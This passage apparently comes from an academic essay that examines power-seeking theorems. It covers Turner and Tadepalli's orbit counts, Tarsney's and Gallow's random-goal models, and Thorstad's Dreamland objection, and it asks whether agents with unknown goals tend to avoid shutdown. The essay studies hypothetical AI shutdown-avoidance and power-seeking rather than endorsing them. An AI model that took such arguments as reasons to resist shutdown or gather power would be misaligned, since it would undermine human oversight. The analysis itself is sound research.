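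The n has to be a whole number, which loses a little precision. If dying leads to 2 final states and living to 51, only 25 separate copies of the first set fit into the second, so the guaranteed share is 25/26. Turner conjectures that the true ratio can replace the whole number, which would raise the share to 51/53. If the agent picks the best of 53 final states and all their utilities differ, the share is exactly 51/53, because each state gets the highest utility equally often across the permutations.

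### How unequal the weights can be

Equal within-orbit weights are a strong assumption, which raises the question of how unequal they can become before the conclusion changes. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem contains no weights, but two bounds follow from it with little extra work.

Suppose that within each orbit the most probable member is at most r times as probable as the least probable one, whose probability is w. If k members favour death, at least nk favour survival. The members favouring survival have a total probability of at least nkw, and those favouring death have at most rkw. The odds in favour of survival are therefore at least n/r. This holds in every orbit, so it holds for the prior as a whole, whatever weight each orbit has.

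With n = 2, Pac-Man's death can become the likelier outcome only if r exceeds 2. This bound can't be improved. If the two versions that favour death have probability 1/4 each and the other four have 1/8 each, then r is 2 and Pac-Man dies with probability 1/2. If those probabilities are instead 0.3 and 0.1, then r is 3 and he dies with probability 0.6.

Reversing a majority of a million to one requires r to exceed a million, but some reasonable priors easily produce ratios that large. A simplicity prior gives a function less probability the longer its shortest description is, typically halving the probability for every extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits gives a factor of slightly more than a million. A simplicity prior may not reverse the majority, because the functions that favour death need not be the ones with short descriptions. But we can't rule out a reversal from the size of n without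 some knowledge of which functions are simple.

The other bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Under the uniform prior on the orbit of (10, 5, 0), death has a probability of 1/3. Death is likelier than survival only if its probability exceeds 1/2, so the observer's prior must be more than 1/6 away from the uniform one. Any distance greater than 1/6 is enough if all the shifted probability moves from versions that favour survival to versions that favour death.

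Ties make a majority more fragile by this measure. When a single state carries all the reward in the eight-state environment, the right room has more POWER than shutdown under two of the eight versions of the reward function, shutdown has more under one, and the other five are ties. The uniform prior on that orbit gives the right room's versions a total probability of 2/8 and shutdown's 1/8, so moving just over 1/16 from the right room's versions to shutdown's reverses the order. The margin is 2 to 1, as in Pac-Man, but a much smaller change in belief reverses it.

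A concentrated prior can go well past both bounds. Suppose a programmer wants to check that the game-over screen works and asks for an agent that gets itself killed. An observer who knows this might give (10, 5, 0) a probability of 0.7 and each of the other five versions 0.06. Pac-Man then dies with probability 0.76. (10, 5, 0) is almost twelve times as probable as each other version, and the distance from the uniform prior is about 0.53. If the observer had put the same 0.7 on (0, 10, 5) instead, Pac-Man would survive with probability 0.88. So whether a concentrated prior overturns the count depends on which versions it favours.

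A larger n helps much less against concentrated beliefs than against mildly uneven ones. For an orbit with a majority of exactly n to 1 and no ties, the distance needed to reverse the order is more than (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)), which approaches 1/2 from below as n grows. Someone who puts more than half of their probability on a single function that favours death should therefore expect death, even if a million of its rearrangements favour survival.

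## Random agents in decision trees: which results need symmetry between outcomes

Someone with a concentrated prior over an agent's goals has no reason to treat an orbit count as a forecast. Tarsney instead considers an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal. He explicitly models that ignorance with equal weights within each orbit. Some of his results do not need those weights, so his paper helps show which claims about power depend on a prior over goals.

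### Trees, lotteries and a random agent

Tarsney's agent faces a decision tree. At some nodes the agent picks a branch, at others chance determines the branch with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes (he assumes at least three). Unlike the robot in the Hall, the agent collects nothing along the way and cares only about the final outcome. A strategy fixes what the agent does at every choice, and so determines the probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from more lotteries, although "more" can be defined in several ways.

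Suppose some faulty vending machines dispense tea, coffee or cocoa, with known odds for each button. A machine with one button offers one lottery over the drinks. A machine with several buttons offers each button's lottery and every mixture of them, because the agent can choose a button at random. The agent goes to the machine that has the lottery with the highest expected utility, and picks at random if there is a tie.

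Tarsney calls a utility function "randomly generated" if it comes from a distribution that is symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform. "Symmetric" is his word for exchangeable. A regular distribution gives positive probability to every region of positive volume in the space of utility functions, so no goal is ruled out in advance. An almost surely non-uniform distribution gives probability zero to functions that assign every outcome the same utility, which would in effect leave a system with no goals.

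Symmetry gives equal weight to every function in the same orbit, but the other two conditions put almost no limit on how weight is divided between orbits. A regular distribution can put 99.9 per cent of its probability on the permuted versions of one function and spread the rest over all the others.

Tarsney then asks when a ranking of branches predicts what such an agent will choose. A ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two branches as the lower-ranked one, whichever distribution of this kind its utilities came from. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked branch, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

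### Results that hold goal by goal

The simplest of Tarsney's four power relations is inclusion, which ranks one branch above another if the first offers every lottery that the second does and at least one more. Suppose one vending machine has a single button and another has the same button plus a different one. No agent can do worse at the two-button machine, whatever it likes to drink. This is true of each goal separately, so it holds under any prior, including certainty about a single goal. Regularity is needed only to show that the agent is strictly more likely to choose the two-button machine, because it ensures that some goals favouring the extra button have positive probability.

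Interiority is a stronger condition. It requires all the weaker branch's lotteries to lie inside the stronger branch's set, away from its boundary, so that the agent can shift any of them slightly towards any outcome. Suppose one machine has a single button that gives each drink with probability 1/3. Another has three buttons, each of which gives a different drink with probability 0.4 and the other two with probability 0.3 each. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three drinks does strictly better at the second machine, by pressing the button most likely to give its favourite. The result therefore holds for every agent, given only the condition that rules out complete indifference.

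The strength of the preference still depends on the goal. Suppose that, with probability p, the three-button machine is certain to give the agent its least favourite drink. An agent that wants only tea, and values it at 1, accepts this risk if 0.4(1 − p) exceeds 1/3, so p must be below 1/6. An agent that likes tea and coffee equally and values cocoa at 0 accepts it only if p is below 1/21.

Several familiar claims about instrumental convergence fit these two relations, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and it could presumably get the same one by surviving and doing nothing. An agent with free information can always ignore it, so the information never removes a lottery. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, makes every lottery available. Tarsney therefore expects to predict more about agents that could come close to absolute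 power, unless such an agent already has excellent prospects without it or would have to give up too much in the attempt.

One objection is that these results are nearly true by definition. J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, writes that if power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively with no drawbacks, then of course power is useful, but so are birthday candles with no drawbacks. Tarsney accepts that the proofs are elementary, but replies that they still show that agents may take risks to gain power. He concedes that a more serious limitation is that real options nearly always involve trade-offs, so one option's lotteries rarely include all of another's.

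### Results that need symmetry

To compare more options, Tarsney allows relabelling outcomes. Permuted inclusion ranks one branch above another if it offers a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, plus something more. Permuted interiority requires the relabelled copy to lie in the interior.

His example of permuted inclusion uses two vending machines. The left machine has one button, which gives tea with probability 1/2, coffee with 1/3 and cocoa with 1/6. The right machine has two buttons. One gives tea with probability 1/3, coffee with 1/2 and cocoa with 1/6, and the other gives tea with 1/6, coffee with 2/3 and cocoa with 1/6. Swapping tea with coffee turns the left machine's lottery into the first of the right machine's, so the right machine confers more power in this sense. But an agent that prefers tea to coffee goes left, and one that prefers coffee to tea goes right. Under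 a symmetric distribution these two preferences are equally likely, so permuted inclusion is weakly but not strictly convergent.

Here the even odds come entirely from symmetry. An observer who is 90 per cent sure that the agent prefers tea to coffee should expect it to go left with probability 0.9, even though the right machine ranks higher. In the inclusion example, no observer could have a similar reason to expect an agent to prefer the one-button machine, because no goal makes it the better choice.

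Permuted interiority makes the convergence strict. Suppose the right machine's buttons allow small shifts from the swapped lottery in every direction. Then an agent that likes tea and coffee equally, but not cocoa, will strictly prefer the right machine, and so will agents with a slight enough preference between tea and coffee. Regularity gives these agents positive probability, so they break the tie in favor of the right machine.

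Tarsney states both of these results for any permutation, which is too broad. Suppose the left machine's only button gives tea 1/2, coffee 1/3 and cocoa 1/6, as before, and the right machine's only button gives tea 1/6, coffee 1/2 and cocoa 1/3. Moving tea's probability to coffee, coffee's to cocoa and cocoa's to tea turns the left lottery into the right one, and reversing these moves turns it back. By Tarsney's definition, each machine is therefore at least as powerful as the other, so weak convergence requires a random agent to split evenly between them.

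A random agent need not be equally likely to go left and right. An agent that wants only tea goes left, while one that wants only coffee or only cocoa goes right. If a symmetric distribution puts nearly all its probability on those three goals, the agent goes right with probability close to 2/3. Tarsney's proof assumes that a set of lotteries beats its permuted copy exactly as often as the copy beats the original, which is guaranteed only if the permutation is an involution, meaning that applying it twice changes nothing. Both results hold if we restrict them to involutions, as Turner and colleagues do in their theorems. Tarsney's own example uses a swap, which is an involution, so it isn't affected.

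The table lists the conditions that each proof uses, with that restriction in place.

| Relation | Convergence | Conditions on the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | strict | regular |
| Interiority | absolute | almost surely non-uniform |
| Permuted inclusion | weak | symmetric |
| Permuted interiority | strict | symmetric and regular |

### Why power gives no complete ranking

Even with symmetry, many pairs of options remain unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no measure of power both ranks every pair and predicts what a random agent will do.

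With three outcomes, the proof needs two machines. The first lets the agent rule out one drink and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. The second lets it raise one drink's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. The utilities below are in the order tea, coffee, cocoa.

| Utilities | Ruling one out | Raising one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 4/5 | rule one out |
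| (1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 | raise one |

Each machine treats the three drinks alike, so permuting the utilities never changes which machine is better. The first machine is better under every version of (0, 1, 1), and the second is better under every version of (1, 0, 0). The result here therefore depends only on the across-orbit weights, not on the within-orbit weights.

If we rescale the utilities so that the best drink has 1, the worst has 0 and the remaining one has m, then using the first machine to rule out the worst drink is worth 1/2 + m/2, and using the second to make the best drink more likely is worth 3/5 + m/5. The first machine is therefore better whenever m exceeds 1/3. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, m is uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses the first machine with probability 2/3. But under a symmetric, regular distribution that puts nearly all its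 weight close to the permutations of (1, 0, 0), the agent almost certainly chooses the second.

A complete ranking must place one machine at least as high as the other, and whichever machine that is, some distribution that meets all three conditions makes the agent likely to choose the other one. One candidate measure that Tarsney mentions is the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. The first machine scores about 0.69 on this measure and the second 0.65, but that order is a poor guide to what an agent that values only one drink will choose.

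Tarsney describes the two kinds of agent as easy and hard to please. An easy-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly as good as the best, and mainly wants the power to avoid a few bad ones. A hard-to-please agent wants to make a few good ones more likely. We can't tell which kind an agent is merely from our ignorance about which outcomes it values, so we need some information about how it got its utilities to make a forecast.

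### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also starts from ignorance but models it differently. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by a number for each way the world could turn out. He assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, and that each number is as likely to lie a given distance above this mean as the same distance below it. He also assumes that the numbers are independent, so knowing how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't help us predict how much she likes the others.

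Gallow's conditions don't require exchangeability, since they allow the numbers for one world to vary much more widely than those for another. Exchangeability doesn't guarantee the conditions either, since draws from an urn without replacement are exchangeable but not independent.

Gallow proves that, for any two acts in a one-off choice, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. To see why, reflect her desires about the mean, so that each number above it becomes one the same distance below it, and vice versa. This reverses her preference between the two acts but leaves the distribution unchanged. So under Gallow's conditions Sia is equally likely to prefer either of the two machines whose probabilities differ by one place, whereas a distribution that is only symmetric between outcomes could give 2/3 against 1/3.

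Even if each act is as likely as not to beat any other, three or more acts may not be equally likely to be best. Gallow assumes here that Sia's utilities for worlds are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, which makes the prior exchangeable too. Her expected utility for an act then varies more widely if the act leaves less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to one outcome for certain, and a third spreads its probability over an enormous number of worlds. The third act's expected utility is almost always close to the mean, so it is best only if both of the others fall below the mean, which has a probability of about 1/4. The other two acts each have a probability of about 3/8 of being best.

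Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later. Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of four others. If all five values come independently from the same distribution, today's prize is best with probability 1/5, so she waits with probability 4/5. With only Gallow's three general conditions, the bias can almost vanish. If the value of today's prize varies enormously and the values of the others hardly vary, today's prize is best nearly half the time. The large majority for waiting again depends on an exchangeable prior, because it assumes the same distribution for every prize.

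The remaining bias he finds is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia can keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. If she keeps them, she gets whichever of two worlds she prefers, while changing them leads to a single third world. If her desire for each world is drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her present desires with probability 2/3.

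Gallow doesn't find biases towards survival, cognitive improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. He gives a case in which a bias towards having later choices doesn't favour staying alive. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing opens up more possible plans, so if Sia settles on a whole plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow's "bias" only means a probability above 1/n when there are n options, so with a thousand options a biased choice can still be very unlikely.

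### If the agent cares how it got there

Gallow thinks real choices are what he calls grand-world decisions, in which a description of the world includes what the agent did. If Sia most wants to calculate digits of π, we shouldn't rule out that she would rather not interrupt the calculation to take over the world.

If every outcome records the branch the agent took, two branches never lead to the same outcome. Being dead and being alive but idle, for example, count as different outcomes, and an agent might prefer the first. One branch therefore can't include the other's lotteries, so the two of Tarsney's four relations that need no symmetry never apply. Permuted interiority never applies either, because no branch can give a positive probability to every outcome. Only permuted inclusion can still apply, and it gives just a weak result that depends on symmetry.

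Tarsney also considers whether an agent might be averse to seeking power as such. He thinks no goal would then be absolutely convergent. He suggests that the weaker claims might still hold, since someone ignorant of the agent's preferences should think an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. This argument also relies on symmetry, but between attitudes to seeking power.

### Is symmetry what ignorance requires?

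Gallow posted a draft of his paper on a forum under the title *Instrumental Convergence?*, and a commenter objected that similar worlds should have similar values, so their values can't be independent. This also counts against Tarsney's symmetry. Under a symmetric distribution, every pair of outcomes has the same correlation, so a world with 1,000 paperclips is expected to be no closer in value to one with 1,001 than to one with none. But even if you know nothing about what an agent wants, you can expect it to value the worlds with 1,000 and 1,001 paperclips similarly. This is a serious problem for justifying symmetry by ignorance, separate from the paradoxes that come from redescribing the outcomes.

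Another commenter thought that Gallow's even odds between plans missed the point, because nearly all the best plans might begin with "improve technology" even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. The commenter proposed an example in which an agent has a million time steps, and improving technology lets it make larger changes to the world without giving it more actions to choose from. Gallow had replied that two biases work against each other in such cases, since power-seeking plans are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he had no idea which was stronger. The commenter then suggested making the environment fully predictable, so that neither bias applied.

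If the value of each complete history is an independent draw from one distribution, there is no bias in this example, because every first move leads to the same number of histories. The commenter's intuition makes more sense if similar histories have similar values, as in the smooth random functions they suggested. Larger changes then reach histories that differ more in value, and the best of them will tend to be better. So the case for improving technology seems to need a prior with this kind of structure, which neither Gallow's independence nor Tarsney's symmetry allows.

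Gallow told another sceptic that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find, to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis, and that critics should say which one they would use instead. Some later work tries to do without a distribution. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the incentive from premises about persistence. It concedes to Gallow that a direction without a magnitude gives an incentive but not a prediction. The result must also depend heavily on those premises, because Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each. One of his examples is an agent whose only goal is to kill itself.

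Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which rejects part of what Gallow concedes to Bostrom. Thorstad thinks Gallow has shown that nobody can establish problematic power-seeking without substantive assumptions about the agents, and adds that these should cover how the agents learn and what environment they train in.

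Neither Tarsney nor Gallow argues that real systems will have random goals. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument and sets aside the worry that training Sia for a task would make her more likely to want to do it. Tarsney writes that he has given no argument for treating the goals of actual future agents as randomly generated "or anything close to randomly generated". He adds that, for all he has shown, those agents might predictably have values that disincline them to seek power.

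## The Dreamland problem: how the list of states changes the count

An observer can treat outcomes symmetrically only after listing them, and the list affects the answer. Thorstad shows this by modifying the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state. He replaces the shutdown state with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each Dreamland state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

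If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent can do in either room. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay where it is. The agent enters at one of them and then stays in or moves between the other two, just as it would in the right room. Turner and colleagues' theorem about optimal choices then implies that, in every orbit, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering either room.

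A bigger Dreamland produces a bigger majority. Suppose Dreamland has 96 states, all the rewards differ, and the agent is very patient. The agent then enters Dreamland whenever the largest reward is there. This happens in at least 96 of every 100 versions, because the two rooms together have only four states where the agent can spend its time. With the single shutdown state, the agent shut itself down in at most a third of versions.

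Thorstad thinks this leaves anyone who uses the theorem to warn about AI with two bad options. They can accept that most goals favour Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, since we could tell AI systems about Dreamland and most of them would go there and count sheep. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If a large network of states affects the agent's choice no more than a single state does, the fact that shutdown is a single state tells us little about whether the agent will avoid it. In his earlier working paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad adds that we would then have to discuss how agents evaluate states, and the theorems would no longer help much.

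Accepting the result is coherent if the theorem only describes the sizes of sets. The result is absurd as a safety measure, because anyone relying on it would have to believe that a system with an unknown goal probably prefers some way of counting sheep to anything it could do in the rooms. But a forecast that the system will avoid the single shutdown state relies on the same equal weights, so it's hard to trust that forecast and reject the one about sheep.

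Dreamland is also a problem for reading the count as a measure of how easily an agent could have ended up with a different goal. Adding 96 idle states doesn't change anyone's ability to design agents, but it turns a majority against shutdown into a much larger majority for doing nothing useful.

### Several ways to lose at Pac-Man

In the Pac-Man example, he could end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and he survived in four of the six permutations of his utility function. Now suppose the game has k different game-over screens, and Pac-Man can choose which one he gets by choosing which ghost to run into. If all 2 + k endings have different utilities, each ending has the highest utility in the same share of permutations. Pac-Man survives when a fruit has the highest utility, so he survives in 2/(2 + k) of the permutations.

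| Game-over screens | Versions of the utility function | Versions favouring survival | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 720 | 240 | 1/3 |

With four screens, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem gives a 2 to 1 majority for death, the same majority it gave for survival, because the screens contain two separate copies of the fruit endings.

The extra screens have this effect because Pac-Man can choose between them. If a coin toss picks one of two screens instead, he compares the better fruit with the average of the screens. The share of permutations in which he prefers the fruit is then 5/6 if the utilities are 10, 6, 1 and 0, but 1/2 if they are 10, 4, 1 and 0.

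If an observer is sure that Pac-Man values both screens equally, the orbit count over four endings gives no useful answer. With the numbers 5, 5, 10 and 0, the screens must have the two 5s, so only two versions remain, and both favour survival because one fruit has the 10. With 10, 10, 5 and 0, both remaining versions favour death. The answer therefore depends on how likely the first set of numbers is compared with the second, which is set by the across-orbit weights.

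The observer can get the 2/3 back by treating the two screens as one ending and permuting three endings instead of four. This is reasonable, but the reason for doing it is a belief about what Pac-Man cares about.

### Bertrand's chords and Jaynes's straws

The Dreamland problem has the same structure as one that philosophers knew about long before anyone proved theorems about power. The principle of indifference gives equal probability to each alternative on a list, but people can divide up the alternatives differently. If you know nothing about the colour of a car, the list "red or not red" gives red a probability of 1/2, while "red, blue or some other colour" gives it 1/3.

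Bertrand's paradox is a continuous case. It gives answers of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. People agree on which chords exist but disagree about what it means to spread probability evenly over them.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought Bertrand's problem had a unique solution, and Drory (2015) sets out his argument in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*. The problem doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer should be the same for observers who differ only in these respects. He called this the principle of transformation groups. A midpoint determines its chord unless the chord is a diameter, so he looked for a density f over midpoints that has all three symmetries.

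Rotating the circle should make no difference, so f can depend only on the midpoint's distance r from the centre. Changing the scale should make no difference either, and for a circle of radius R this leaves

f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

where q is a constant still to be found. A chord is longer than the triangle's side if its midpoint lies within R/2 of the centre, which under this density has probability (1/2)^q. With q = 2 we get Bertrand's 1/4, and with q = 1 we get 1/2. The method that gives 1/3 has a density of a different form, so Jaynes's scale requirement rules it out.

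To find q, Jaynes imagined throwing long straws at the floor. A straw that crosses two overlapping circles makes a chord in each. If the circle's position doesn't matter, the chords in one circle should be distributed like those in the other, which requires q = 1. Jaynes also threw actual straws at a circle on the floor, and the results agreed with his answer of 1/2.

Drory objects that the last step already assumes a way of choosing chords. What it means for a chord to stay the same when the circle moves depends on how the chord was made, and throwing a straw without regard to the circle is only one way to make one. He argues that the same three symmetries yield each of Bertrand's answers, depending on the procedure one has in mind. He also describes a simple experiment whose result matches a symmetry argument but not Jaynes's answer. In his view, the straw experiment doesn't independently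 confirm Jaynes's analysis, because the analysis was about straws from the start.

Permutations play roughly the same role for goals as rotations and translations do for chords in Jaynes's treatment of Bertrand's paradox. A finite list of states makes the problem easier, because symmetry under every permutation fixes the weights within each orbit exactly, whereas Jaynes had to interpret what moving the circle meant. But we still have to choose the list, much as Drory says we have to choose a procedure for drawing chords.

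Jaynes's approach suggests a further symmetry that might settle the list of states. It requires the answer to stay the same when someone splits one state into several that the agent values equally. The Pac-Man count fails this test because it falls from 2/3 to 1/2 to 1/3 as the number of screens grows. We also can't simply add the requirement to exchangeability. If the prior is exchangeable over all four endings and the two screens are certain to have equal utility, then every pair of endings is certain to have equal utility, so Pac-Man is indifferent among them all.

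### Screens, presses and histories

People can agree on what can happen and still attach the agent's utilities to different things. Suppose a robot has a red button and a blue button and makes three presses, looking at a screen after each. If it presses red first, the screen goes dark and stays dark whatever it presses next. If it presses blue first, the screen turns white, and after each later press it shows the colour of that button.

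The table shows how often blue is the better first press when all the utilities differ. In the top row, the robot keeps pressing forever, collects a reward at every step and is very patient, so the better first press depends on which screens it can keep returning to.

| What has a utility | Possibilities after red | Possibilities after blue | Share favouring blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state, at every step | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
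| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The sequence of presses | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| The sequence of presses and screens | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The gaps widen as the robot makes more presses. With fifty presses, the majority for blue is more than 500 trillion to 1 if the robot's utilities attach to whole sequences of screens, but still only 2 to 1 if they attach to the final screen. If they attach to the presses, there is no majority.

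In the bottom two rows, the robot can tell pressing red, red, red from pressing red, red, blue, even though the screen stays dark in both cases. Every sequence of presses is then equally likely to be the best. So random utilities over whole histories, which record the agent's actions and observations, give no reason to expect any regularity in its behaviour, including a tendency to keep the screen on.

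A goal like this seems strange, and hardly anybody is likely to want a robot to care which dead button it presses, but this can't be derived from the theorems.

### Does the agent's perception settle the list?

Turner answered a version of this worry in a forum post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (MDP stands for Markov decision process). A copy on his website is titled *MDPs are not subjective*. A forum user called ofer had raised the worry by imagining a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If we include the blog in the state, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, and every state has equal POWER when the rewards are independent draws from one distribution. Whether the student has a reason to seek power would then depend on whether we chose to include the blog.

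Turner writes that he used to think the theorems needed subjective modelling decisions of this kind but now thinks this is wrong. When engineers train an agent, they decide what it receives as input (such as game screens or camera images) and what it can output. Those two encodings and how the environment works determine the model. The claim that the red ghost's game-over screen is really five googolplex different states is a false claim about how the agent's inputs are encoded. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

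This is a good answer to anyone who splits states only in their imagination, but it doesn't answer Thorstad, because he proposes to build Dreamland. If the agent's inputs distinguish the sheep-counting states, they belong on Turner's list, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. Turner should accept this, given his own reasoning about the googolplex of game-over screens.

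Adam Shimi objected in the comments that the subjectivity moves into the choice of the agent's interface. He suggested a Pac-Man with only three states, one for the start, one for the ghost and one for living happily ever after. Going right then leads to a single final state, as going left does, so it is no longer power-seeking. Shimi thought the choice was still limited in practice, because a good model needs enough states for the agent to perform well but few enough to be usable, and models that strike this balance are probably similar. The three-state version fails because an agent using it couldn't play well. But playing well means scoring well on some goal, so requiring good performance already favours the distinctions that matter to that goal.

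Turner replied that it is an empirical question which interface engineers use, and that he doesn't claim there is a single right one. To make a prediction, he would take the environment, consider the encodings engineers might give the agent, and fix a distribution for each encoding over the goals we expect to assign. Then he would apply the theory. He thinks it plausible that the encoding won't affect the predictions much, but he doesn't claim this. The procedure is sensible, but the distribution it requires is a prior over goals. The encoding limits which differences a reward function can respond to, but doesn't determine which ones it does respond to.

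### A log that nobody reads

The longest exchange under the post was about a log of the agent's actions. Ofer argued that someone could add such a log to any environment without affecting anything else in it. The log would make POWER equal everywhere and so would seem to destroy instrumental convergence, which he found implausible.

Suppose the utility of the robot with two buttons depends on the final screen, and the numbers 10, 5 and 0 go to the dark, red and blue screens in some order. Four of the six possible utility functions favour pressing blue first. If the final screen also shows the list of presses, there are eight final screens, of which four are dark, two red and two blue. The original six functions still exist, but each gives the same number to screens that differ only in the list. Counting every rearrangement over the eight screens gives 1,260 functions in three orbits. Within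 each orbit, as many functions favour pressing red first as pressing blue first, and only the original six don't depend on the list.

Turner agreed that most goals over the enlarged list of states don't favour any particular action. A reward function can now reward any sequence of actions, by giving 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. Writing a reward for Pac-Man, based only on the states of the game, that makes a patient agent begin by circling the level counterclockwise is much harder. Turner noted that carrying over a distribution from the original environment involves heavy structural assumptions about the new one, because every function in that distribution ignores the log. He still expected instrumental convergence in practice, because he thought the goals we might want to give an agent are "very structured", and he suggested a simplicity prior as a first approximation.

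Ofer wanted to weight reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI system pursuing them. This is plausible, but it puts assumptions about goals back in. It is also unclear how much a simplicity prior would help. Ofer thought it would make goals that depend on the log rare, but Turner didn't find this obvious, because many simple functions refer to the log.

Ofer's stronger point was that in a deterministic, reversible environment, the complete present state determines the whole past, including the agent's actions, except where two actions have the same effect. A sufficiently detailed description of such a world therefore contains a log of those actions even if nobody installs one. So including every physical detail doesn't guarantee a majority for survival and can remove it.

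Turner answered this objection for cases where the agent is really destroyed. The artificial log goes on recording the agent's choices after it has been blown up, but a dead agent can't affect what a security camera records. Ofer accepted that where an agent can lose its influence, POWER should track keeping it. In the robot example, the even split depends on the log recording presses after the screen goes dark. If pressing red first cuts the power and ends the record, red leads to one history and blue to four, and the 4-to-1 majority returns. So the log is a weaker objection for real shutdown than for something like ofer's sales chatbot, whose messages might still be recorded after the customer closes the window.

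### Counting only the differences that matter

Someone who wants most permuted reward functions to favor survival despite Dreamland can say that we should count only differences between states that matter under plausible goals. The game-over screens then form one ending, because hardly any goal depends on which screen appears.

The observer doesn't have to be certain. Suppose there is a probability s that Pac-Man values all k screens alike, in which case the count over three endings applies, and otherwise the count over all 2 + k endings applies. He then survives with probability

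s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 2/(2 + k)

With four screens, survival is more likely than death if s exceeds 1/2, and with an enormous number of screens the threshold rises to about 3/4. So however many screens there are, a moderately confident belief that they are interchangeable is enough to make survival more likely than death. A person could reasonably hold that belief about game-over screens or kinds of sheep.

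But the same test applies to the fruit. If Pac-Man wants any fruit and doesn't care which, the cherry and the apple also count as one ending, and survival is optimal in only half the versions. The original 2/3 depends on a goal that distinguishes cherries from apples but not one game-over screen from another. The claim that survival leaves an agent with trillions of options likewise depends on the agent's goal distinguishing those futures, and it may not distinguish most of them.

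This seems a fair assumption for many goals. People who build systems mostly want particular things done in the world, and they care more about which of those things happen than about what a system does while idle. The assumption is much weaker than specifying the agent's goal, but it is still a substantive claim about goals, and it can fail. A cleaning robot that wants a tidy room may value thousands of tidy arrangements equally. If it can reach one of them and then shut down, the number of other things it could have done gives it no reason to stay on.

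## Montezuma's Revenge: reward functions that people write

Anyone who says that a cleaning robot cares only about tidiness is guessing what its owner would ask for. Turner and Tadepalli help to show how much such guesses matter by counting goals in a second video game, Montezuma's Revenge, in two ways. They first allow any rewards, and then only rewards of a kind that a programmer might write.

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player explores a temple full of deadly traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains one key, which the player needs to open a door and get out. The game is hard for AI agents because it rarely awards points. Turner and Tadepalli ask how many reward functions would lead an agent to leave the first room.

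### Any reward for any screen

Suppose the agent acts for 1,000 steps and then gets a reward that depends only on the last screen. In the first count, a reward function can assign any number to any screen. Turner and Tadepalli divide the final screens into outside screens, which the agent can reach only by leaving the first room, and inside screens, which are all the others. If there are at least n times as many outside screens as inside ones, where n is a whole number, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. With 1,000 inside screens and 2.5 million outside ones, for example, the majority would be at least 2,500 to 1. They don't count the actual screens, but the ratio must be very large, because the outside screens show many rooms with many combinations of score and inventory.

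The proof applies the n-fold theorem from the Pac-Man example. An agent can open the door, walk out, come back and finish on a screen that it could also have reached without leaving. Turner and Tadepalli count such screens as inside ones, so if anything they undercount the agents that leave.

As with Pac-Man's game-over screens, the size of the majority depends partly on the display. Cropping the score out of the agent's view would probably shrink the majority, even though the game itself would not change.

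The result also depends on whether the rewards belong to screens or to actions. The agent has five possible first moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four kill it. If each first move has its own reward and the agent picks the best, reward functions that favour one of the other moves outnumber those that favour climbing down by 4 to 1. If each final screen has its own reward instead, most reward functions favour climbing down, because the agent has to survive to reach most of the screens.

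### Four weights instead of millions of numbers

Turner and Tadepalli recognise that people don't usually write a separate number for each screen. A typical function of that kind, they say, would look like "random noise" to a human. Their second count uses a weighted sum:

reward = a × keys + b × swords + c × torches + d × amulets

where the number of each item is what the agent holds on the last screen. The programmer chooses only the weights a, b, c and d, and permutations now rearrange those four weights, so an orbit has at most 24 members.

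For an agent that maximises this reward perfectly, Turner and Tadepalli prove a majority of at least 3 to 1 for leaving. The first room offers only a key, while an agent that leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. If the four weights differ, the key has the highest weight in 6 of the 24 arrangements and one of the other items does in 18. The earlier majority was enormous, and the only change is that the programmer now sets the reward by choosing four weights.

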